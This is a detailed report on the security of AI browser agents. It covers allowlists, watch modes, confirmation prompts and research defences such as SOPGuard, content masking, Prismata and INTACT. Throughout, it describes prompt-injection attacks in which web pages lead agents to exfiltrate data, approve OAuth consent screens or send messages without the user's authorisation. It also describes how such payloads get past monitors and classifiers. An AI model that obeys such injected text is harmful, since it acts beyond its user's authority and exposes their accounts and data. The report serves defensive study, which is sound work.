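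This gives 14,760 combinations of payload, disguise and position, and the approved site itself never changes. The paper describes the tool but reports no attack success rates, so it doesn't show how often agents with allowlists fail.

The tool's results need careful interpretation. Commenters usually can't write in a page's header or scripts, so a test that places injections there assumes a more powerful attacker. The tracking server can also miss successful injections. If the allowlist stops the agent from contacting that server, the log will be empty even if the agent tried to obey. A real attacker might still get the data by having the agent post it on the approved site, as Comet did on Reddit.

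### Sensitive sites missing from the list

Anthropic says it probably hasn't found every site in its blocked categories and asks users to report any it missed. Sensitive sites are particularly hard to list because a small clinic's booking page or a company's payroll portal may look like any other business site.

Anthropic also recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare, government or other sensitive accounts, which in effect keeps the agent logged out of them. This is more reliable than a blocklist because it also protects accounts on sites missing from the list, as long as the user never signs in to them in that profile.

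### Tasks that need a login

Some of the tasks OpenAI suggests for the cloud browser, such as finding flights, need no account. Others, such as comparing plans in a utility account or updating records in accounting software, would be impossible for a logged-out agent.

Anthropic's advice shows how hard it is to keep an agent away from sensitive sites. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* suggests using Claude in Chrome to work through an inbox. But Anthropic's safety page strongly advises against using the extension on sites that contain other people's personal information, as almost every inbox does.

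Anthropic has also loosened the default for importing logins into Cowork's built-in browser. When it released the browser in August 2026, the import list left banking, email and single sign-on sites unticked (single sign-on lets one account open many others). By 25 November, the list ticked these sites by default. Cookie import is also on by default for companies on the Team and Enterprise plans. An owner can turn it off, but Anthropic says cookies imported earlier stay until they expire or the user clears them.

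This change, along with the new sign-ins in ChatGPT's cloud browser and Claude's looser rule on financial sites, gave agents easier access to accounts during 2026. These changes probably made the products more useful, but they also left users more dependent on the model and its classifiers.

The stricter settings clearly make agents less useful. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Neither OpenAI's help pages on Lockdown Mode and Atlas's logged-out mode nor Anthropic's pages on site permissions and administrators' lists give figures for how many people use these settings or how much work the settings prevent. The companies could measure the lost usefulness by running the same ordinary tasks with and without each setting, as Wu, Hong and colleagues did for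 their Supervisor.

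## Watch modes and action confirmations

When a task needs a login, the agent needs access to the account, and an attacker who hijacks the agent gets that access too. Two safeguards rely on the user to catch such misuse. In watch mode, the agent works on sensitive sites only while the user is looking at the tab. An action confirmation requires the user to approve a specific step, such as sending an email, before the agent takes it. Neither requires the user to recognise the payload, because a user can reject an email without knowing why the agent wrote it.

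### Watch mode

OpenAI's Operator launched in January 2025 with a watch mode. On certain sites, such as email services, the agent stopped when the user became inactive or left the page, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). The user could resume the task on returning.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT agent's watch mode turned on when the agent reached a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. Watch mode therefore also covered later pages, where a malicious email could still influence the agent. OpenAI said Atlas also paused on some sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching.

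OpenAI gave examples of sensitive sites but no full list. When Rehberger tested Operator in early 2025, it told him to monitor its work on GitHub and Outlook. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, he suspects that a model looked for personal data on the screen instead of checking the site's name against a list.

Watch mode can detect whether the user has left the page or gone idle, but not whether they understand what the agent is doing. It also makes an agent less useful, since users who have to watch every step might as well do many of the tasks themselves.

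That may be why newer products don't seem to rely on watch mode. OpenAI still listed it on the ChatGPT agent help page in September 2026, but has withdrawn that agent. Its successor, ChatGPT Work, is meant for longer tasks with many steps, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. OpenAI's 2026 help pages on its Chrome extension and its desktop browser's site tools describe permissions and confirmations but don't mention watch mode.

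As of 29 November 2026, Anthropic advised users to stop Claude if it opened unexpected sites or asked for sensitive information. Anthropic didn't say that Claude pauses when the user looks away.

### What needs approval

The table uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pages, plus press coverage of the newest ChatGPT extension in OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026). The Google details come from Cybersecurity360's summary of a post Google published on 4 August 2026.

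| Product and date | Does the user have to watch? | What needs approval | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 (withdrawn) | On email and some other sites | Final steps such as purchases, emails and deletions | The model, plus a monitor for injections |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (withdrawn) | After reaching a sensitive account | Similar steps, including changes to who can open a file | The model, plus automated monitors |
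| ChatGPT desktop browser, September 2026 | Not mentioned | Sharing personal information, purchases, deletions, messages and changes to account permissions | Not fully explained; an extra check reviews each use of a site's tools |
| ChatGPT Chrome extension, November 2026 | Not mentioned | Each new site by default; browser history and moving files every time | The site's host name or the type of access |
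| Claude in Chrome, default mode, November 2026 | No, but Anthropic advises staying alert | Financial sites, downloads, entering sensitive information, and other actions that a classifier flags | A classifier checks every action |
| Gemini in Chrome, August 2026 | No, but a log shows each step | Finalising a contract, starting a transaction, sending mass messages | Not stated |

Operator often asked for confirmation with a short question in the chat, such as whether to send an email it had drafted. Other requests appeared as a separate warning with buttons to pause or resume. Rehberger found that the most detailed warnings explained what was about to happen, but most warnings were generic and didn't show which text on the page might be malicious.

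ChatGPT's newer confirmation requests give more detail. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will send, where and why, and asks for confirmation immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the site or the task.

The details in a confirmation request help only if they are correct, and a hijacked agent may repeat what the attacker told it. The Operator system card includes an example of an injection that OpenAI considered mitigated. The user had asked Operator to check their email, and Operator asked whether it should complete a survey linked in one message. It said that the message was from the user and that the user had requested the survey. The user could still refuse, but the question made the survey sound legitimate.

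### Who decides when to ask

In Operator, the model made most of the decisions about when to ask the user for confirmation. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, Willison (2025) quotes the standing instructions that Rehberger extracted from Operator. The model had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.

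If the model decides when to ask for confirmation, an injection can stop it from asking, because the model has already read the attacker's page. In Zenity's attack on Atlas, the payload claimed that the user had already agreed to the messages, and Atlas sent them. OpenAI now states that instructions from a website can't authorise a sensitive action. If the model has to apply that rule itself, a good enough payload might still cause it to break the rule.

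An attacker may also fool a separate classifier, such as the one that checks Claude's actions by default. That classifier can see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic, so it may read the same malicious text as the agent.

Fixed code isn't susceptible to prompt injection. A program can compare a host name with a list of approved sites and request the user's permission whenever the name isn't on the list. ChatGPT's Chrome extension also requests permission each time it needs the user's browser history, and OpenAI offers no option to always allow it.

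Fixed code can't distinguish a harmful message from a harmless one, so a rule that covers all messages will interrupt the user for every one. A narrower rule can miss other ways to take the same action, as when Atlas ordered through Amazon's shopping assistant.

The program also has to make sure that a person answers its confirmation requests. In LayerX's attack on Claude through another extension, a script repeatedly approved Claude's requests. 1Password's optional prompt is safer in this respect because it appears in a pop-up that the agent can't see.

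Even an accurate monitor can interrupt users fairly often. Operator's injection monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts from red-team sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If those errors were independent, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause. Rehberger still got past the monitor by refining his payload.

### How often OpenAI's agents asked

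OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. In January 2025 it reported that the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI (2025) reported 94% in May, after moving Operator to its o3 model.

The July system card for ChatGPT agent gives slightly lower figures for both versions of Operator, without explaining the change:

| Agent | First reported | Reported in July 2025 |
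|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

OpenAI says the test underestimates how often ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation. Among the most serious actions, it asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

OpenAI presents these figures as evidence about the agent's own mistakes, not about attacks. In a separate test, ChatGPT agent's model resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data and send it to an attacker. OpenAI doesn't report how often the agent asked for confirmation in the other 33%, which would show whether confirmations still work once an attacker has misled the model.

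The system cards also don't report how often the agents asked for confirmation unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% on OpenAI's test but be very tiresome to use.

In Rehberger's tests, Operator usually asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but the first time he tried to make it change his GitHub status, it did so without asking. He couldn't reproduce this. In other tests, he got Operator to disclose private profile details through steps that rarely triggered a confirmation. He reported the attack to OpenAI, and it had stopped working by the time he published it.

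### An agent that clicks "Approve"

Some confirmations come from a website instead of the agent. For example, when another company's program requests access to an account, the service shows a consent screen for the account holder to approve. An agent in a logged-in session can click the approval button itself.

*The Agent Clicks Approve*, by Md Imran Hossen of the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, tests whether text on a web page can make an agent do this. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. The attacker had added a two-sentence note that linked to the consent screen and presented the access request as holding up the work.

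In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending steps in a setup guide. The attacker's note supplied a webhook, a web address to which the service would send billing event notifications.

Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 on a test server, with agents that used Browser Use and either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. All 53 consent attacks and all 20 webhook attacks succeeded. When he replaced the malicious notes with harmless ones, the agents made no unauthorised change in 92 runs. Every consent screen that the agents approved included the word "privileged". One version also asked the reader to review the details first, but this made no difference.

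The webhook result is more open to dispute because the user had told the agent to follow the guide. Hossen counts it as unauthorised because the user never chose the address. The consent result is clearer because approving access was not part of writing a summary.

The 100% rate comes from one direct, visible note in each scenario. On another version of the consent pages, GPT-5.4 approved access in four of ten runs. When Hossen made the note less direct and put it in small print, GPT-5.4 never approved access, while Haiku approved it in four of ten runs. The agents had none of the confirmations that finished products have, so the tests don't show that ChatGPT or Claude in Chrome would click the button without asking.

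Hossen then tested two defences. The first was an instruction telling the model that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The second was a check at the service, which received a list of what the task authorised before the agent started and refused anything else. The table shows the results for Haiku on the consent task:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Authorised approvals completed |
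|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check at the service | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With so few runs, the instruction's small benefit could be due to chance. The instruction seemed to work much better on pages whose addresses and code labelled the attacker's content as untrusted, where only one attack in ten succeeded, but real attackers won't label their pages like that.

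Across both scenarios and both models, the service's check stopped all 70 attacks and allowed all 73 authorised actions. The agents still tried to carry out every attack, often more than once, so the check did not prevent them from being hijacked.

The check also caught approvals for the wrong account. When the user approved access to one account and the page requested another, Haiku approved the page's request in all five runs, and the service refused each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight of its runs and didn't approve.

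This check would be harder to run on a real service. The service would need a way to tell that an agent was using the session, and it would have to receive the list through a channel that web pages couldn't alter. Hossen's program for turning the user's request into a list recognised only the two forms of authorised request he had written. The check would also refuse a legitimate webhook if the user hadn't named its address.

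Blocking the agent may not end the attack, because the agent can pass the attacker's request to the user. In 49 of the 53 consent runs that the check blocked, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step. A user who trusts the report may then click the approval button, and the service would have no basis for rejecting the approval.

### How people respond to requests

People fall for similar tricks. Hossen cites consent-phishing campaigns in which attackers lured people into clicking the button on a genuine consent screen, and a 2020 study in which users granted browser permissions they hadn't intended to give. Neither example shows how people respond when an agent asks for approval.

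*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) argues that conventional permission systems don't suit agents. It describes a user study of what influences people's permission decisions and a model to predict them, according to UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*. Such a model could reduce the number of permission questions users have to answer. But if someone normally lets an agent read email, the model would probably predict "allow" even when an attacker had caused the request. The prediction would have to depend on the current task as well as the user's habits.

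The same lab surveyed 21 proposals for agent permission systems and compared five commercial agents with the academic literature. Its paper on Janus, a framework for testing ways to involve users in permission decisions, evaluates six designs and is due in May 2027.

OpenAI's confirmation figures measure how often the agent asks for confirmation, but not how users respond. Those responses matter a great deal. In Liao and colleagues' tests of Operator, attacks succeeded about four times as often if the user approved everything as they did if the user stopped them whenever asked. No real users took part in those tests.

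There is also little evidence on whether people watching an agent notice that it has been hijacked. Zenity's file theft through Comet ran in the background, and the agents in Seip and colleagues' tests nearly always finished the user's task too. These cases suggest that people could easily miss a hijacking, but they don't measure how often people would miss one.

### Whether confirmations are worth the interruption

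The best argument for confirmations is that one question can prevent a mistake that is hard to undo. OpenAI ran an early version of Operator without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 mistakes, eight of which were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

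That estimate doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose steps that don't trigger a confirmation request, or can make the request look reasonable. The estimate also depends on the user spotting the mistake. A wrong recipient is fairly easy to spot in a draft email, but a user who sees a request to open Google Drive may assume the task needs it. Zenity's attack on Claude exploited this by adding Drive to the plan the user approved.

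A confirmation is therefore more useful when ordinary code fills in the important details, such as the recipient and the exact data, than when it relies on the agent's summary. The code must also ensure that the agent performs exactly the action the user approved. Hossen cites two 2026 studies, one on people approving a summary that differed from what ran and another on systems that attached a person's approval to a different operation.

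Frequent requests can also make approval a habit. If an agent asks for approval five times a day and an attacker causes one of those requests each year, the user will see 1,824 legitimate requests for every malicious one, and may stop reading them long before the malicious one arrives. Asking only about serious actions would help. Anthropic's default mode reduces the number of requests by letting a classifier approve lower-risk actions, but users then depend on the classifier to identify the actions they need to review.

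Critics can also object that confirmations make users responsible for a security problem they can't fix. OpenAI advises users to check that each action is correct and that any information shared is appropriate. Anthropic says users remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, even though Claude takes many actions without asking in its default mode.

Users have to make part of the decision themselves, because only they know whether they wanted to send a particular email or buy a particular item. But they shouldn't have to work out whether a web page has manipulated the agent. A company can at least make it easier to review what happened. Chrome's history marks the pages the agent visited on its own, according to Cybersecurity360. Websites' own logs may still show only the user's name, as Nunzio Fiore of the Italian AI company Memori told the publication, so an investigator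 may not be able to tell whether the user or the agent clicked a button.

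## Defences enforced outside the model

Hossen's check at the service worked because ordinary code, rather than the model, decided what to allow. Google and several research groups have applied the same principle to the software around the model.

Defences enforced outside the model start from a pessimistic view of it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker whose text reaches a model can make it output anything. Real models resist most payloads, but a defence that holds under this assumption will also hold against payloads that nobody has written yet. Training and classifiers don't offer this guarantee, because developers can test them only against the attacks they have.

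### Planning before reading the page

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a design for agents that call tools. One model plans the actions from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the emails or documents and returns values for the plan but can't add steps. Code can check each step because a tool call specifies the action. A call to send an email, for example, includes the recipient, subject and text.

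A browser agent's actions give much less information about their effects. In *Prismata*, Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) point out that the same command to click on a numbered element might buy a product, reply to a review or open an advert. A defence has to examine the page to find out what a click will do, and the page also contains the attacker's text. They conclude that CaMeL's approach can't transfer directly to the web. They have an interest in that conclusion because they are promoting a rival design, but attempts to adapt CaMeL have run into this difficulty.

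Foerster and colleagues (2026) adapted it to computer-use agents by having the planner write the whole plan at once. Injected text can't add steps to the plan, but the planner can't look at the screen to decide what to do next. Nikolić, who also worked on that design, and her colleagues say this limits its flexibility. Piet and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent write a program from a fixed set of commands for each website. Someone has to build and maintain those commands for every site the agent might visit.

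### Tracking where data came from

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS to enforce the same-origin policy on the agent. SOPGuard lets the agent read pages normally but checks what it writes.

Suppose the agent has looked up a prescription on a pharmacy site, and the user then asks it to reply to a comment on Reddit. The comment contains an instruction to include the prescription number. SOPGuard's five parts would handle the copy like this:

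1. The label database stores the data the agent has read or produced, separately from the agent's conversation. Each entry lists the origins the data came from and any earlier entries used to produce it.
2. Labelling happens when the agent reads the prescription page. Code saves the page's text in the database with the pharmacy's origin.
3. Label propagation covers anything the agent works out for itself, such as the total cost of two prescriptions. SOPGuard asks the agent's model which entries it used, and the total inherits their labels.
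4. Detection runs before the agent types into Reddit's reply box. SOPGuard looks up the text in the database, or runs label propagation if it finds no match, and compares the text's origins with Reddit's.
5. User confirmation follows because the origins differ. SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows a pop-up that names both sites, with buttons to approve or deny the copy.

A user who wants to send a delivery address from a shop to a friend on Discord can approve the copy. The stricter rule Trail of Bits proposed would have blocked the copy.

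On SOPBench, the researchers' own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. The researchers found no significant change in the agent's performance on four sets of ordinary tasks, although with five runs per set they could have missed a small loss.

Wang and colleagues don't count a copy as a violation if the user approves it, so their result of zero violations shows that SOPGuard caught the copies but not that real users would have refused them.

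Label propagation is more doubtful because it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool. SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model by labelling everything the agent writes with every origin it has visited. But then a user who had checked their bank earlier that day would get a warning about an ordinary Reddit reply.

The model's labels were fairly accurate when there was no attacker. Wang and colleagues scored them by overlap with the correct labels, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 on data from two to ten origins, and GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

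An attacker can target this step by adding a false claim that the text to be posted comes only from the Reddit page. If this misleads the model, the text gets Reddit's label and passes the check. In 100 test cases, handwritten payloads hardly raised the violation rate, and payloads refined by an automated attacker raised it slightly, after many more attempts. The attack is difficult partly because copied text often exactly matches a database entry, so SOPGuard doesn't need to use the model.

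SOPGuard also doesn't address harm within one site, such as a hijacked agent that deletes the user's account. Its detection step checks text that the agent writes into a page, but several attacks on Comet put the stolen data in a web address and had the browser open it. A complete version would have to treat opening an address as a form of writing.

### Hiding untrusted text from the agent

Nikolić and colleagues' system, Untrusted Content Masking, keeps the attacker's text away from the agent by replacing comments, reviews, adverts and other untrusted content with labelled placeholders. The agent can see where a review is on the page but cannot read it.

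If the task depends on the review, the agent can ask a quarantined model a question about it. The agent must choose the type of answer in advance: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list of up to ten. Code rejects any answer of the wrong type. Even an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can only make it give a wrong answer, because a "yes" can't contain an instruction to visit a website.

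The system guarantees that text in a masked area can't give the agent new instructions, however the attacker words it. This guarantee holds only if the site's owner is honest and every untrusted element is labelled correctly. Nikolić and colleagues hope that owners will add the labels themselves, and found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.

In tests on ten imitation websites, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, probably because the agent had less clutter to deal with.

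On a working copy of GitLab, masking made a few tasks impossible. For example, the agent couldn't name a project's top contributors, because a name doesn't fit any of the permitted types. The agent could do these tasks again when the researchers let the quarantined model return text that a user had approved, but the guarantee then depends on the user spotting anything malicious in that text.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the system's security with strengthened versions of the WASP attacks, because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The stronger attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 17% of tests with no defence, 8% with a warning in the model's instructions and 0% with masking. When the researchers left the element containing the payload unmasked, the rate rose to 6%. Given the margins of error, that is no better than the warning, so a single missing label can remove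 the system's main advantage.

This is a problem for sites whose owners don't add labels. Nikolić and colleagues had a model infer the labels from a page's structure, with all the text removed so that an attacker couldn't influence the model. Their results imply that it missed about 7% of the untrusted groups of elements on Booking.com, about 10% on GitLab and none on Reddit. These results are good for inferred labels, but the guarantee requires the labels to be complete.

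Wrong answers from the quarantined model can also cause harm. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the agent asks the quarantined model about each one in turn and acts on the first "yes". An attacker with a project on the list could try to trigger a false "yes", which would give Marko access to the wrong project. The attacker would have to guess the task and fit the attack into a project name. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

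### Limiting the agent to what the task needs

Prismata doesn't need labels from site owners. It removes or restricts content the task doesn't require and disables unneeded buttons.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to order a bow tie, and a product review contains an instruction to reset her password. Prismata judges each button separately. It shows Alice's request to a model, along with the button and the page elements that contain it, from the top of the DOM down. The review isn't among the elements that contain the account settings button, so it can't affect the model's judgement that ordering a bow tie doesn't require that button. Code then disables the button for the agent.

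Sometimes the chain itself contains the attacker's text, for example when a button sits inside a profile that displays a username. Prismata therefore also checks each chain one layer at a time, and determines who controls a layer before revealing the next. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything underneath as user content without reading it. Lower layers can't gain more trust than the ones above them. This rule comes from the Biba model, a 1977 scheme for protecting the integrity of computer systems. When the two checks disagree about a button, the stricter one applies.

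Prismata can fail if the attacker's text appears before any clue about who wrote it. Villa and colleagues studied 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages and found this problem in 94, or 0.1%. That figure understates the problem, because only 1,086 of the pieces contained anything to click or fill in, and the 94 cases are 8.7% of those. Most were ordinary links, which Villa and colleagues consider low-risk, and 15 were buttons, form fields or similar controls.

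They tested Prismata with GPT-5.4-mini on imitation websites, using three kinds of malicious pop-up:

| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| User tasks finished under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| User tasks finished with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The last row means that, with Prismata, the agent failed about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. In a set of 20 tasks, Prismata also raised the cost of running the models from $1.11 to $1.62, even with caching.

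Prismata is well suited to blocking pop-up attacks because pop-ups resemble adverts, which it can usually remove without affecting the task. Its test on WASP's attacks is weak evidence that it works, since the unprotected agent fell for only one of 21. The results for attacks designed to adapt to Prismata are better evidence. On a set of 20 tasks, those attacks succeeded 65% to 100% of the time without the defence and never with it.

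Villa and colleagues assume that the site itself is honest and has the usual protections against malicious scripts. Prismata works on text, so it doesn't cover agents that use screenshots. It also can't stop an attack that stays within the task. If a user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to read the reviews, and a fake one may lead it to buy the wrong product.

### Checking actions in Chrome and at the website

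Google's December 2025 post on Chrome's security describes a second model, called a critic, that reviews each action the agent proposes. The critic sees information about the action but not the page, so an attacker can't give it instructions through page text. But it can judge only what that information reveals, and an attacker can try to make a harmful action look routine.

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit which sites' data the agent can use. Chrome hides a frame from the model if the frame's origin is unrelated to the user's task. This should block many versions of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's framed-page attack. In their tests in early 2026, Gemini did read a cross-origin frame, but the user had asked about the frame's contents, so Chrome may have treated it as relevant.

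Google also described a classifier that scans pages for injections, and offered bounties of up to $20,000 to researchers who break Chrome's protections. In August 2026, Zenity showed gaps in the protections by using Gemini to reach programs on the user's computer.

ceLLMate, a 2025 research design by Meng and colleagues, checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. A click on a button may be hard to interpret, but the request it triggers tells the site exactly what to do. The difficulty is that someone has to explain those requests to the browser. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, writes that ceLLMate depends on each website publishing a map of its requests and their meanings. He doubts that sites will do this kind of work, because they have been slow to adopt even established security measures.

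### Judging one page element at a time

Iqbal argues that checking origins misses much of the outside content on a page. When an advertising company's script adds a button to a news site, the browser treats the button as the news site's own. Chrome's check on frames wouldn't catch it, because the button isn't in a frame.

Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element on 1,270 home pages in September 2026. The browser's usual method missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because his method counts some of a company's own domains as third parties, such as the one Sam's Club uses for images.

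His system, INTACT, uses these records to control an agent. It shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a list of the actions chosen so far, which contains no text from the page. For each element, the model decides whether to click it, type in it, select something from it or leave it alone. Code then applies the decision to that element only. The code blocks actions the element doesn't support, such as a click on a plain heading, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

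In one of Iqbal's examples, a user on an insurance comparison site wants to open Insurer A's quote, but an attacker has added a note telling AI assistants to open Insurer B's. A conventional agent that read the whole page opened Insurer B's quote. INTACT's model also read the note, but the note had nothing to click, and the model's decision about it couldn't affect either insurer's link.

Iqbal then placed attacks in copies of 1,091 real pages and instructed the model to obey any injected instruction. The conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, but these could only trigger a request for the user's approval. Most of them involved a fake "Continue" button or form field that belonged to the attacker. When the attacker placed such a button or field directly in the page instead of in a frame, about 43% of attacks led to an approval request. The attacker's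 request may then look like a normal part of the task, so the user still has to recognise the attack.

INTACT wouldn't interrupt people very often. On 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, the plan involved no third-party elements and so needed no approval.

The model's limited view makes some tasks harder. For example, it can't compare prices in different parts of a page because it never sees them together. Iqbal reports that INTACT lost functionality on 3.7% of tasks, meaning those for which a language model judged the conventional plan suitable but not INTACT's. That figure is uncertain because nobody carried out any of the plans, and the judge couldn't reach a verdict on about a third of them. The judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans as clearly unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones.

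INTACT is also slow. It took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running more of the steps in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version.

Another weakness is that INTACT trusts everything the site delivers, which would normally include user comments and reviews. A malicious Reddit comment couldn't direct the agent to the user's account settings, because the model decides on the comment separately. But if the comment contained a link, the agent might click it without asking. Content masking would hide the comment, so the two systems could complement each other.

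### Screening pages for injections

BrowseSafe, from Perplexity, includes a detector that examines pages for injections before the agent acts on them. The detector has to recognise an attack from its content, so unlike the designs above, it needs no information about who wrote each part of a page. But an attacker can keep changing the content until the detector misses the attack.

Wang and colleagues tested BrowseSafe and four other detectors on pages from SOPBench. For each of the five kinds of destination, they used 100 pages with injections and 100 clean pages from the real web:

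| Kind of page | Injected pages BrowseSafe missed | Clean pages it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| X | 47% | 7% |
| Discord | 64% | 23% |
| GitHub | 41% | 39% |
| Reddit | 61% | 35% |
| Google Forms | 63% | 37% |

Wang and colleagues wrote their payloads to look like natural content for each site, which may have made them harder to detect. None of the other detectors had both a low miss rate and a low false-positive rate. WebSentinel, which some of the same researchers developed, missed at most 1% of the injected pages but flagged up to 44% of the clean ones.

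Even a perfect injection detector couldn't prevent every leak, because private data crossed between sites in SOPBench's tests even without an attacker. Detectors are still useful on sites where the stricter designs can't be relied on. Nikolić and colleagues recommend them as a fallback for unfamiliar sites, whose owners may be dishonest.

### What each defence leaves open

The results for SOPGuard, content masking, Prismata and INTACT come from their designers' own tests. Some tests used attacks from other researchers, but the designers chose and adapted those attacks. BrowseSafe's results in the table above come from a separate team, which was proposing a competing defence.

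| Mechanism | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves open | In a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning before reading (CaMeL and its computer-use version) | Page text that adds steps to the plan | False values used in a legitimate step | No, research designs |
| SOPGuard | Copying data from one site into another without approval | Harm within one site, false labels, copies the user approves | No, research version of BrowserOS |
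| Content masking | Instructions in correctly labelled content | Unlabelled content, wrong answers from the quarantined model | No, research code |
| Prismata | Actions that the task doesn't need | Manipulation within the task, attacks through images | No, research prototype |
| Chrome's critic and Agent Origin Sets | Actions that don't fit the task, frames from unrelated sites | Harmful actions that look routine, third-party content outside frames | Yes, Chrome |
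| ceLLMate | Requests that break a site's policy | Sites that haven't published a map of their requests | No, research design |
| INTACT | One element's text directing actions on another | Links in users' comments, third-party actions the user approves | No, research code |
| BrowseSafe | Injections that its detector recognises | Reworded injections, leaks without an injection | Yes, Perplexity |
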